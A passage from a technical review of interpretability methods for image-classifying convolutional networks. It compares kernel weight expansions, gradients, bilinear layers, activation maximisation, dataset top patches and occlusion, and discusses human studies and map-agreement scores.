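where b runs over the narrow channels, c over the wide ones, and B(b, c) is the weight from c to b. The 1 by 1 kernels have no spatial extent, so the result is the same height and width as K, and each slice now belongs to a channel that has a better chance of a clear label. There is a rectification between the two layers, which the product ignores.

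Unit 208 of mixed3b, the next block, shows that expansion can also simplify a description. The five mixed3a units with the strongest weights to it distinguish black and white from colour, so one could describe unit 208 as a mixture of five such detectors. Voss and colleagues expanded the weights one layer further back, to conv2d2, the last ordinary convolution before the parallel blocks, and drew the eighteen largest. Together they show that the unit responds when the centre of its field has no colour.

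The signs of the weights explain why. A black-and-white detector has mostly negative weights on colour channels, so it responds when colour is missing. If a later unit has a weight of 2 on such a detector, and the detector has a weight of −3 on a colour channel, the later unit's expanded weight on that colour is 2 × −3 = −6. The size of this expanded weight is less reliable than its sign, because once some colour has pushed the detector's output to zero, more colour cannot lower it further. The expanded weights instead imply that unit 208's response keeps falling.

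Expanding weights across more layers can also preserve structure. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* factored the expanded weights from six of the detectors to conv2d1, one layer before conv2d2, and again obtained one factor for fine texture and one for coarse. Opposing routes can also cancel, as in the boundary detectors of mixed3b.

Weights expanded across many layers tend to form smooth lobes, which Voss and colleagues compare to pictures of electron orbitals. Their example is a mixed3b unit traced back to conv2d1. They find such lobes typical and take them as a hint of rich spatial structure, but aren't sure how to interpret them. Some of the smoothness probably comes simply from combining kernels layer after layer, which blurs them together, in the same way that the number of routes from a pixel to a unit increases towards the centre of the field.

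### A three-pixel example

A tiny network is enough to show how the expansion can give a wrong preferred input. It has three pixels, x(0), x(1) and x(2), and two first-layer units that share one kernel:

h(0) = ReLU(x(0) − x(1))
h(1) = ReLU(x(1) − x(2))

A second-layer unit computes y = h(0) − h(1). Without rectification this becomes

y = x(0) − x(1) − x(1) + x(2) = x(0) − 2x(1) + x(2)

so the expanded weights are (1, −2, 1), apparently a detector for a dark pixel between two bright ones. By the first-layer argument, the best input of length one would be this pattern divided by √6, or (0.41, −0.82, 0.41).

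In the real network, that input gives h(0) = 1.22 and h(1) = 0, so y = 1.22. The input (1, −1, 0), scaled to length one, gives h(0) = 1.41 and h(1) = 0, so y = 1.41. No input of length one gives a larger y, because y cannot exceed h(0) and, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, x(0) − x(1) cannot exceed √2. The linear copy ranks the two inputs in the wrong order, predicting 2.45 for the expanded pattern and 2.12 for the true optimum. Using a slope of ½ for both rectifications would halve both predictions without changing their order.

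The error comes from h(1). Its weight in the second layer is negative, so in the linear copy a negative h(1) raises y, and a bright third pixel makes h(1) more negative. In the real network h(1) stops at zero, so the third pixel can at most avoid lowering y, which it does whenever it is at least as bright as the middle pixel. At (1, −1, 0) it already is, so brightening it further only takes energy from the other two pixels, which determine y.

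The mistake does not lower the response if we limit pixel range instead of energy. If each pixel may lie between −1 and 1, the signs of the expanded weights give (1, −1, 1), which reaches the true maximum of 2. But (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, −1) also reach it, so the expansion wrongly implies that the third pixel must be bright.

### The gradient at one image

Taking the gradient of the real network at a particular image avoids the need for the linear copy. The gradient passes back through a rification only where the response is positive for that image, and through each pooling window only to the largest response. The gradient of a class score is called a saliency map. Fu notes that such maps often look noisy, and guided backpropagation modifies the backward pass to clean them up.

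The three-pixel network has four possible gradients, depending on which units are active:

| Pixel values | Active units | Gradient of y |
|---|---|---|
| Falling from left to right | h(0) and h(1) | (1, −2, 1) |
| Lowest in the middle | h(0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Highest in the middle | h(1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| Rising from left to right | none | (0, 0, 0) |

The expanded weights are therefore exact when pixel values fall from left to right, since both units are then active. But the best pattern according to these weights, (1, −2, 1), is lowest in the middle, so the weights are not exact for it. The gradient at that pattern is (1, −1, 0), which gives the true optimum once scaled.

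A gradient holds only while the same units stay active. At the image (2, 1, 0) both units equal 1, so y is 0 and the gradient is (1, −2, 1). By that gradient, raising the third pixel by 3 should raise y by 3. But y rises only to 1, because h(1) reaches zero once the pixel has risen by 1. For a rising image such as (0, 1, 2), the gradient is zero for every pixel, so it doesn't show what would excite the unit.

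Averaging the gradient over many images brings back the original problem. If the three pixels are independent and follow the same distribution, falling and rising values each occur a sixth of the time, and the other two rows each occur a third of the time. The average gradient is then (0.5, −1, 0.5), half the expanded weights. Voss and colleagues suggest factoring the gradients from many examples, which can keep the different cases apart. They also suggest finding the largest gradient one unit can have with respect to another, as a best case for the connection between them. In the three-pixel network, the largest derivative of y with respect to the third pixel is 1, the same as its expanded weight, but y reaches it only when the third pixel is darker than the middle one.

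### Layers that can be read exactly

Another approach is to change the network so that its nonlinear step has an exact algebraic description. In a bilinear layer, two kernels w and v each form a weighted sum of the input, and the layer multiplies the two sums:

response = (w·x)(v·x)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained image classifiers with bilinear layers and analysed them from the weights alone. Multiplying out a unit's response, (w·x)(v·x), gives a sum over pairs of inputs, Σ Q(i, j)·xᵢxⱼ, with Q(i, j) = ½(wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ). When an output, such as the score for one class, adds up many of these products, its matrix Q is the corresponding sum of their matrices.

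Q is symmetric, so one can break it down into eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular patterns e₁, e₂ and so on, each of length one, with a number λ attached to each:

response = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

This is exactly the same function as before. If x has length one, the squares add up to one, so the response is largest when x is the eigenvector with the largest λ, and the maximum is that λ. We can therefore compute the preferred input from the weights, much as in the first layer of an ordinary network.

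If w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the response is the product of two pixels. The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with λ = 0.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with λ = −0.5. For a given energy, two equally bright pixels give the largest response, and a bright pixel beside a dark one gives the lowest. Two equally dark pixels give the same response as two bright ones because the projections onto the eigenvectors are squared. A bilinear unit can therefore respond alike to a pattern and its negative, as AlexNet's unit 132 does, and we can see this from the bilinear unit's weights.

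Pearce and colleagues tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. Their network had a linear layer, one bilinear layer and a linear classifier. The leading eigenvectors for a digit resembled the whole digit or one of its strokes. For the digit 5, the first two showed the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two showed the bottom curve. Eigenvectors with negative λ corresponded roughly to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the leading eigenvectors showed local edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a small fraction of the 512 values of λ for the digit 5 were far from zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. When they retrained the network from a new random start, the top eigenvector was similar, with a cosine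 of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, taken from an interpretability challenge. The network had to label an image as true if it resembled either a hidden target (a particular handwritten 1) or the target's negative. The weights yielded one large positive λ, whose eigenvector matched the target with one sign and the target's negative with the other. That eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so they had to train a bilinear one.

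An exact reading of the weights can still produce a messy picture. Networks trained without added noise had eigenvectors with large weights on stray pixels near the border, where digits rarely appear. These weights affected classification, since a pattern built from the eigenvectors and added only to border pixels made the network misclassify digits. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), reports that adding noise during training removed the border weights and improved accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also made the pictures smoother, but it lowered accuracy.

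None of this can be applied to AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet or InceptionV1 as they stand, because their units use rectification. The image results come from shallow, non-convolutional networks trained on small greyscale images, and the evidence that bilinear layers reduce performance only slightly comes mostly from language models. Stacking two bilinear layers already produces products of four inputs, which a single matrix cannot represent. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues had to find meaningful output directions by training a separate network on the model's activity, so the analysis again relied on data. They also expect the eigenvectors to be harder to interpret when many values of λ are large. Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so if a unit responds to two overlapping patterns, those patterns cannot both be eigenvectors.

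## Finding the inputs that drive a unit most

The mistakes in the three-pixel example came from the linear copy. One way to avoid them is to run the real network and look for the inputs that give the unit its largest responses, either by computing an image or by searching a collection of photographs. Researchers use both methods to check what they have read from the weights. Both methods have their own errors, and a photograph doesn't show which part of it raised the response.

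### Gradient ascent on the image

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the computed kind under the name activation maximisation. They look for the image x that solves

maximise a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where a(x) is the unit's response before the nonlinear step and ρ is a fixed length. This is the energy limit from the first layer, so for a first-layer unit the answer is again a rescaled copy of the kernel. A deeper unit has no such formula, and the algorithm climbs towards an answer instead:

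1. Draw every pixel of a starting image at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to every pixel, using one backward pass.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + η∇a(x).
4. Rescale the image to length ρ, the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the response hardly rises any more.

In the three-pixel network, the ascent corrects the error in the linear copy. With ρ = 1 and η = ½, we start from the misleading pattern that the expanded weights gave, (0.41, −0.82, 0.41). In three steps, the response y rises from 1.22 to 1.35, 1.39 and 1.41, and the third pixel falls from 0.41 to 0.09. The gradient there is (1, −1, 0), so each step leaves the third pixel unchanged and the rescaling then shrinks it.

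Without the rescaling, y would rise by 1 at every step while the third pixel stayed at 0.41, so the look of the final image would depend on when one stopped. Erhan and colleagues put no limit on individual pixels, so the result can contain values that no photograph has. They found that forcing pixels into the range from 0 to 1 gave worse results on handwritten digits, and they argue that a picture meant to resemble a kernel need not be a valid image.

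Erhan and colleagues tried gradient ascent on two kinds of network with three hidden layers, trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. For each unit they ran nine random starts and kept the image with the highest response. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Most patterns also excited their own unit much more than the others in the layer. For second-layer units, they compared the results with Lee and colleagues' weighted sums of first-layer kernels. The sums seemed to contain only parts of the features that gradient ascent found, and gradient ascent gave sharper pictures, although they had no objective measure and judged this by eye.

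On patches 20 pixels wide, the ascent no longer reached the same optimum from every start. AlexNet's second-layer units have larger fields, 51 pixels wide. Some starts can also fail. In the three-pixel network, one step from (0, 0.8, 0.6) leads to an image that rises from left to right, where the gradient is zero, and the ascent stops at y = 0, far below 1.41. Running the ascent from several starts and keeping the best result guards against this.

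Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) report in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that random starts often end in similar images, even for units that respond to several distinct patterns. Agreement between starts is therefore weaker evidence that a unit prefers a single pattern than it seems.

### Noise, and what a prior adds

In networks trained on photographs, ascent without further restrictions tends to produce fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly drives the bell pepper output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees no pepper in it.

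The energy limit helps to explain this, because it counts energy equally at every spatial frequency. Most of the energy in a photograph lies in broad, gradual changes of brightness, but Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that the gradient of a unit's response often has large components at high frequencies. A unit's sensitivity to very fine patterns matters little on photographs, where those patterns are faint. The ascent, however, adds whatever raises the response most for a given amount of energy, even if it is rare in real images.

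The usual remedy is a prior, a term that favours images with some property of photographs. One either maximises a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty, or applies a correction such as a slight blur after each step. Nguyen and colleagues list many versions, including penalties on extreme pixel values, penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring of the gradient.

For a first-layer unit we can work out exactly what such a prior does to the answer. Write W(f) for the kernel's strength at frequency f and S(f) for the average power of photographs at that frequency. Suppose the limit charges more for frequencies that are rare in photographs:

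Σ |X(f)|² / S(f) = E

The best input is then X(f) ∝ S(f)·W(f), instead of the X(f) ∝ W(f) we got under the plain energy limit. The power of photographs falls off roughly as 1/f². If a kernel is made of two equally strong gratings, one with stripes four times as narrow as the other, the picture would show the fine grating at about a sixteenth of the strength of the coarse one, although the unit responds equally to both at equal contrast. In the first layer we could catch this by looking at the kernel. A deeper layer has no kernel over pixels to check against, and we can't tell from the picture alone how much of its smoothness comes from the prior.

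Another common remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. This removes much of the noise, because only patterns that still excite the unit after such changes survive. But shifting also averages the response over nearby positions, so the picture shows where a feature must lie only to within the size of the shifts. This matters little for a unit whose field covers the whole image, but a good deal at the fourth convolution of VGG16, where the field is 14 pixels wide.

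Researchers mostly chose these remedies because the pictures looked better. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), for example, introduced several priors because earlier pictures had been hard to recognise. The strongest prior is a second network trained to generate realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues run the ascent on the 4,096 numbers that such a network takes as input, so every candidate is an image it can generate. The results have natural colours and whole objects. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, object that nobody can tell which parts of such a picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

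Zhu and Cangelosi store the image as a set of Fourier coefficients, the strengths and positions of its component waves, and run gradient ascent on them for 1,000 steps. They say this suppresses the noise. But in their published algorithm, the Fourier transform only changes the coordinates, and plain gradient steps on the pixels or the coefficients produce the same images once the step size is adjusted. The algorithm's random shifts, rotations and rescalings are more likely to be what reduces the noise. Their pictures for early layers of MobileNet, a small network for phones, show edges and gratings much like first-layer kernels.

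The standard method is still that of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), which combines random transformations with Fourier coefficients scaled to the statistics of photographs. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same high-frequency artefacts from plain ascent and uses the 2017 method to remove them.

### Searching photographs for top patches

Searching a dataset requires no gradient or prior. The search runs the network on every image, records the unit's response at every position, and keeps the image locations with the largest responses. Each image provides one response per position, or 27 × 27 = 729 for a unit in AlexNet's second layer.

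One then crops each top-ranked image to the maximum receptive field. For an input 227 pixels wide, the AlexNet second-layer unit in column i of the map, counting from 0, covers pixel columns 8i − 16 to 8i + 34, and the same formula gives the rows. Near the border, the crop extends past the edge of the photograph, where the network pads with zeros. Görgün and colleagues keep at most one patch per photograph, which prevents overlapping crops of one object from filling the list.

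A top patch is something the network could meet in use, but the search can only find what the dataset contains. If no photograph shows the pattern that drives the unit most, at high contrast and in the right place, the top patches show the nearest available substitutes, and a reader can't tell this from the patches alone. Erhan and colleagues also raise the practical problems of how many patches to keep and how to combine them.

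A patch also shows everything in the unit's field, including parts that don't affect the response. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit whose top image shows a bird on a branch. The unit could be responding to either one. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in early layers, because edges in photographs usually continue for some distance. A unit that responds only to the middle of its field could still have top patches with an edge running all the way across. For a first-layer unit, multiplying each pixel by its weight shows which pixels contribute to the response. A second-layer unit in AlexNet has no such weights for the 51 × 51 × 3 = 7,803 numbers in its patch.

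### Locating the cause within a patch

Occlusion is the most direct test. It covers a small square of the patch with a plain colour and measures how far the response falls. Repeating this across the patch gives a map of the drops. In the three-pixel network, the image (1, −1, 1) gives y = 2. Replacing the first or second pixel with 0, the average grey, lowers y to 1, while replacing the third changes nothing. The map correctly shows that the third pixel doesn't contribute for this image, even though its expanded weight is 1.

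The map depends on the colour of the square. With black (−1) instead of grey, covering the first pixel lowers y by 2, and covering the second has no effect because that pixel is already black. If two equally strong edges lie in the same pooling window, covering either one leaves the maximum unchanged, so the map can show no drop in either place. The square also has edges of its own, which a unit in an early layer may well respond to.

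Deconvolution and guided backpropagation need only one backward pass per patch. Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes as an attempt to approximately reconstruct each layer's input from its output. The method sends a signal from the unit back through the same kernels and, at each pooling window, routes it to the position that supplied the maximum.

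The two methods differ from the ordinary gradient in how they treat rectification. Where the ordinary gradient requires a positive response, deconvolution ignores the response and passes the signal on only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both, so it discards negative gradients. In the three-pixel network, a signal of 1 sent back from y gives these maps:

| Image | Ordinary gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
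|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | (1, −2, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| (1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| (0, 2, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

On the image (3, 1, 0), h(1) is active and lowers y. Raising the third pixel weakens h(1), so the ordinary gradient includes a positive contribution at that pixel. Guided backpropagation removes this contribution because the signal reaching h(1) is negative. The map still contains a negative number, since there is no rectifier between the first-layer kernels and the pixels, but it no longer includes any effect of h(1). This omission is serious for a mixed-sign unit, because a clean map from guided backpropagation shows where the excitation comes from but is not evidence that suppression is absent.

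The deconvolution column is the same for all three images. This network has no pooling, so the image doesn't affect the backward pass. In AlexNet, the image affects it through the pooling positions. The first two layers of VGG16 come before any pooling, so there the image affects only the overall strength.

### Whether the pictures help people predict responses

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people can use such images to predict what a network will do. Each participant saw nine images that strongly excite one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that drive it strongly negative, then chose which of two new photographs also excites the channel. The example images were either photographs or optimised images made with the 2017 method.

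In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks worked through 45 channels. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with optimised images, and close to the 50% chance level with no examples. They were nearly four seconds faster per correct answer with photographs than with optimised images. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with optimised images. When people saw only one image that excited the channel, accuracy fell to 73% with photographs and about 65% with optimised images. Laypeople did as well as experts, and people did not do significantly better on channels picked for their clear pictures than on random ones.

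The comparison favours photographs somewhat, because the two test images were photographs from the extremes of the same ranking. Borowski and colleagues reply, fairly, that the behaviour to be explained is the response to photographs. But the score measures how well people can match pictures, so an accurate picture of a preferred input would score badly if people could not relate it to a photograph. The optimised images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the ascent at the photographs' activation level, the images had little colour contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features.

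Supporters of optimised images say that these images isolate the cause of a response, while photographs also include whatever happens to accompany it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with occlusion in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. One square was placed where it lowered the response most, and the other where it lowered the response least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher response.

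With no examples, people recruited online were right 60% of the time. Seeing optimised images raised that to about 67%, as did seeing photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored 63% without any examples. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the participants. The optimised images therefore helped somewhat, but no more than photographs, even though the task should have suited them. Results varied a lot across the 18 channels studied.

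Both studies took their channels from mixed3a, InceptionV1's first block of parallel kernels, through mixed5b, the last. Mixed3a is the closest either study comes to an early layer. By the receptive-field formula, a 3 by 3 kernel there covers 43 pixels, close to the 51 of AlexNet's second layer, although more rectifiers come before it. Both studies averaged each channel's response over the whole image, so they tested what a channel responds to, not where in the receptive field the pattern must lie. At mixed3a, a 90-pixel square is wider than a single unit's entire receptive field.

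*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine networks, 767 units and more than 130,000 answers. Photographs helped more than optimised images for every network, and accuracy with photographs was about 80%. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test photographs were less extreme, which suggests that people had learned what a unit's strongest inputs look like but little about the rest of its range. The researchers left out the first convolutions because their preferences can be read directly from the kernels. The randomly chosen layers could include early ones in ResNet-50, but the headline figures average over all depths. The nine networks did not include AlexNet or VGG16.

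### Optimised images that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images show almost anything. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from optimised images with 99.5% accuracy. The classifier's output switches each last-layer unit between two sources, so a unit for feathers still responds to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image to activate it produces the picture that belongs to another class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

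Their second method needs no classifier. In a middle layer of ResNet-50, they gave each unit an extra kernel with a bias so low that no photograph in the training set activates it. Optimised images produce much larger responses than photographs, so the ascent activates the extra kernel and then follows it. The optimised images for all 512 units in the layer were nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

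The other researchers studied networks that nobody had tampered with, so these results show only what is possible. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined ordinary networks. They reasoned that a good optimised image for the class "cat" should activate much the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. They found that the two activate largely different units, and concluded that optimised images don't explain how networks process photographs. Their argument concerns images made for units in the last layer. An early unit has only one or two layers beneath it, and the argument doesn't establish whether its optimised image activates unusual units in those layers.

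Geirhos and colleagues also prove that optimised images are guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, and only if one already knows a lot about the network. A first-layer unit is a favourable case because, under the energy limit, its best input and the size of its weighted sum there determine the whole kernel. The guarantee is lost once rectified units feed into one another. In the second layer, one could hide a silent kernel as they did in ResNet-50. One could still find it in the weights, as a first-layer kernel with a strongly negative bias and a large outgoing weight, so the weights can also be used to check the optimised image.

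To address such problems, the VITAL method of Görgün and colleagues adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the references are its top patches. Grass behind an animal in one of these patches would activate many channels unrelated to the unit, so the method weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit's response.

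ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 21% for a version of the 2017 recipe. In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL's images much higher than those of the strongest rival method. For units inside the network, participants rated how closely the image resembled the unit's top patches, which favours a method that builds its images from those patches. The inner units that Görgün and colleagues illustrate come from the last hidden layer. A VITAL image summarises the top patches and can contain only patterns found in the photographs. It is not a preferred input in the sense used here, because the procedure does not seek the largest response.

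## How well the readings agree

A weight map of an AlexNet second-layer kernel is a grid of 25 numbers, while a map made from the unit's responses covers 51 by 51 pixels. Comparing them fairly requires putting both on the same pixel grid, smoothing them to a similar degree and choosing a score to measure their agreement. Each choice can change the result.

### Putting the maps on one grid

The strides put the centres of the kernel's five columns at pixels 9, 17, 25, 33 and 41 of the unit's field, counting from 0. Each weight acts on a pooled value that draws on a patch 19 pixels wide, so a fair picture spreads the weight over a patch of about that size. Fu smooths response maps with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is a thirtieth of the field's width, or 1.7 pixels here. If we drew each weight as a single pixel and smoothed it that lightly, the map would show 25 separate dots and score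 badly for a reason unrelated to the unit.

The first-layer kernels also add some uncertainty about position. An edge detector whose large weights lie at one side of its 11-pixel window can respond to an edge up to five pixels from the window's centre. Shifting and adding the first-layer kernels accounts for this offset, but a weight map does not.

The two maps should also be of the same kind. The map of positive weights, P, should be compared with a map of where stimuli raise the response, and the map of negative weights, N, with a map of where they lower it. The absolute sum, M, should be compared with a map of where stimuli change the response in either direction.

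### Scoring the agreement

The most familiar score is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)² )

Here a and b are the two maps' values at the same pixel, ā and b̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all pixels. A second score, intersection over union (IoU), compares the regions where each map, scaled to a peak of 1, exceeds some threshold such as 0.5. It is the area that both regions cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The third score is the distance between the maps' centres, where a map's centre can be its peak, its centre of mass or the centre of a fitted Gaussian.

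Some simple shapes on a 51 by 51 map, each with the value 1 inside and 0 outside, show how the scores differ:

| Shapes compared | Correlation | IoU | Distance between centres (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 10-pixel squares, one shifted by 5 pixels | 0.48 | 0.33 | 5 |
| A 10-pixel square in the middle of a 20-pixel one | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two 10-pixel squares side by side | −0.04 | 0 | 10 |
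| Two 10-pixel squares 40 pixels apart | −0.04 | 0 | 40 |

Correlation and IoU hardly distinguish an error in position from an error in size, and neither separates a near miss from a distant one. The distance between centres does separate near misses from distant ones, but it does not reflect size or shape.

Correlation can also overstate the agreement between maps that are mostly empty. Suppose two maps have the values 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3, 4 at the same four pixels, so r is −1. If we add one pixel where both maps are zero, r rises to 0. With 96 such pixels, r is 0.66, even though the two maps still rank the four original pixels in opposite order. It is this high because both maps are below average at every empty pixel and above average at the other four. IoU with a threshold of 0.5 gives 0 for the same pair, since the first map keeps only its first two pixels and the second map only its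 last two.

Fu compared two maps for unit 50 of AlexNet's third layer. The maps place the field on different sides, so he expected a negative correlation, but it was positive. Removing the pixels with values below 0.1 did not solve the problem.

A useful baseline is the score between one unit's weight map and another unit's response map. Most effective fields are strongest near the middle, so even unrelated units can score well, and only the excess over that baseline is evidence that the weights locate a particular unit's pattern. The 2,601 pixels are also not independent observations, because the weight map starts with only 25 values.

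### Bars against photographs

Fu's thesis tests on a large scale whether different ways of locating a unit's receptive field agree. He asked whether a method from physiology, in which an experimenter flashes bars at an animal and notes which positions make a neuron respond, would correctly locate the fields of units in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18.

His reference maps came from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each unit he took the 100 patches with the highest responses, at most one per photograph, and ran guided backpropagation on each. He averaged the three colour channels, took absolute values and averaged the 100 results to get the facilitatory map. He made a suppressive map in the same way from the patches with the most negative responses.

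The bar maps came from 33,984 bars, either white on black or black on white, at positions covering the whole maximum receptive field. The bars had four lengths, from 3/32 to 24/32 of that field, three proportions and eight orientations. For the facilitatory map, Fu kept every bar that produced more than half of the unit's largest bar response, drew each one as a white shape weighted by its response, and added them up. The suppressive map used the bars with the most negative responses. Black bars were also drawn in white so that they would not cancel the white ones, so the maps show where a unit is sensitive but not which contrast it prefers.

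In AlexNet's second layer the two methods agreed fairly well. Fu fitted a Gaussian to each map and compared the horizontal centres across units. The two methods' centres correlated at 0.81 for the facilitatory maps and 0.56 for the suppressive ones. The facilitatory figure covers 151 of the layer's 192 units, because Fu dropped those for which the Gaussian explained 70% or less of the variance in at least one of their maps. The dropped units may well include the ones that are hardest to locate, such as units with two separate regions, so 0.81 probably somewhat overstates the agreement for the layer as a whole.

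The correlation between centres fell in AlexNet's deeper layers, both vertically and horizontally. The reference centres there lie close to the middle of the field, while the bar centres are widely scattered. A correlation between centres falls when the true centres vary less, even if the errors stay the same size. For example, if the bar method makes random errors with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the correlation is 0.83 when the true centres have a standard deviation of 6 pixels, and 0.45 when they have one of 2 pixels. The decline in correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the bar method became less precise. But IoU also fell after the second layer, and Fu saw the mismatch in the maps. The pixel-by-pixel correlation showed no clear trend over the same layers, perhaps because the reference maps become much emptier from the third layer on.

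VGG16's scores showed the same decline. ResNet18's scores rose and fell from layer to layer, with the best overlap at the sixth convolution. Fu suspects the skip connections are the cause but leaves the question open. The results also provide little evidence about the very first layers, because he excluded every layer with a maximum field of 21 pixels or less, where many of the bars would be too small to recognise. This removed the first layer of AlexNet, the first two of ResNet18 and the first four of VGG16.

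Fu tested three explanations for the mismatch, one of which was that the reference maps were wrong. To check, he covered squares a tenth of the field wide in the same patches with random noise and recorded the absolute change in response. The resulting maps correlated almost perfectly with the sum of the facilitatory and suppressive maps. This is reassuring because occlusion uses no gradients, but both methods used the same photographs, and correlation is the most lenient of the scores. Because the check recorded only the size of each change, it also can't confirm that guided backpropagation separated facilitation from suppression correctly.

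Colour was another explanation. Unit 50 of the third layer prefers a magenta spot near the middle of its field, but the black-and-white bars placed its field to the right. When Fu added bars in six colours on a grey background, bringing the total to 135,936, mostly magenta bars located the field correctly. Agreement improved for other units too, but on average it still fell with depth. Fu also measured how much each unit's response to photographs changed when he swapped the red, green and blue channels. This sensitivity to colour did not predict how well black-and-white bars located a unit's field.

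The remaining explanation was that bars are a poor stimulus for these units. In AlexNet, no bar, coloured or not, produced as strong a response in any unit as that unit's best natural patch. For most units, the best black-and-white bar produced less than half the average response to the top ten patches. Many units had blank maps because no bar produced a positive response. Fu concludes that many units need a combination of texture, colour and shape.

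That is plausible, but the comparison favoured the photographs. Each photograph had 729 positions, so each second-layer unit was tested on about 36 million patches, a thousand times the number of bars. The photographs probably also had more contrast. Fu scaled them so that each colour channel had an average standard deviation of one, which puts pure black and pure white at roughly −2 and 2, while the bars used values of −1 and 1. Biases aside, doubling a pattern's contrast roughly doubles a unit's response, so contrast alone could explain much of the gap. It could also explain some of the blank maps, since a weak stimulus may fail to overcome a negative bias.

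The bar maps are also less precise than they look, because each map includes the whole of every bar, even if the unit responds to only one end of it. Fu also tried 113,280 circular patches of stripes, and a set of shapes that physiologists had used on monkeys. Both left large imprints of the stimuli on the maps, so neither could be used to locate a field. He chose the cutoff of half the maximum partly because cutoffs between 0.4 and 0.7 gave the closest match to the reference maps in AlexNet. This choice favours agreement, which makes the poor results in the deeper layers more convincing.

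Both of Fu's maps are based on responses. Guided backpropagation uses the weights, but only along the paths that are active for a given photograph. Fu did not compare either map with a summary of the kernel, so his study tests spatial readings in general rather than kernel summaries. It does show that in AlexNet's second layer, a unit's excitation falls in about the same part of its field for two very different sets of stimuli. A weight map for that layer can therefore be checked against a reasonably stable location, at least for excitation.

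### First-layer kernels beside average patches

Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, directly compared a kernel with an image made from responses. They trained ResNet34 and a copy of it without skip connections. For a given unit, they averaged the patches from all the ImageNet validation images that gave it a positive response, and called the result the mean preferred stimulus image.

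For a first-layer unit we can work out what this average should look like. If the pixel values follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and C is the matrix of covariances between pixels, then

mean patch ∝ C·w

where w is the kernel. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so multiplying by C blurs the kernel. Expressed in frequencies, the average is S(f)·W(f), the same product that the smoothness prior gave for an optimised input. Photographs aren't normally distributed, so the formula is only approximate, but it explains why fine stripes can be prominent in a kernel and faint in the average patch. A low correlation between the two pictures would therefore not show that the kernel had been misread. It would be fairer to blur the kernel by C first.

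For one channel of each network, Kobayashi and Shouno print the kernel next to average patches from three depths, where the receptive fields are 11, 27 and 59 pixels wide. In ResNet34, channel 18 looks similar at all three depths. They attribute this to the skip connections, which add a channel's earlier output to its later one. They also ran gradient ascent on single units, starting from a blank image, and the resulting images resembled the average patches. In the higher layers, the averages showed only broad tendencies, while the optimised images showed more detail. They judged all of this by eye and gave no score, so the comparison is more an illustration of agreement in the first layer than a measurement of it.

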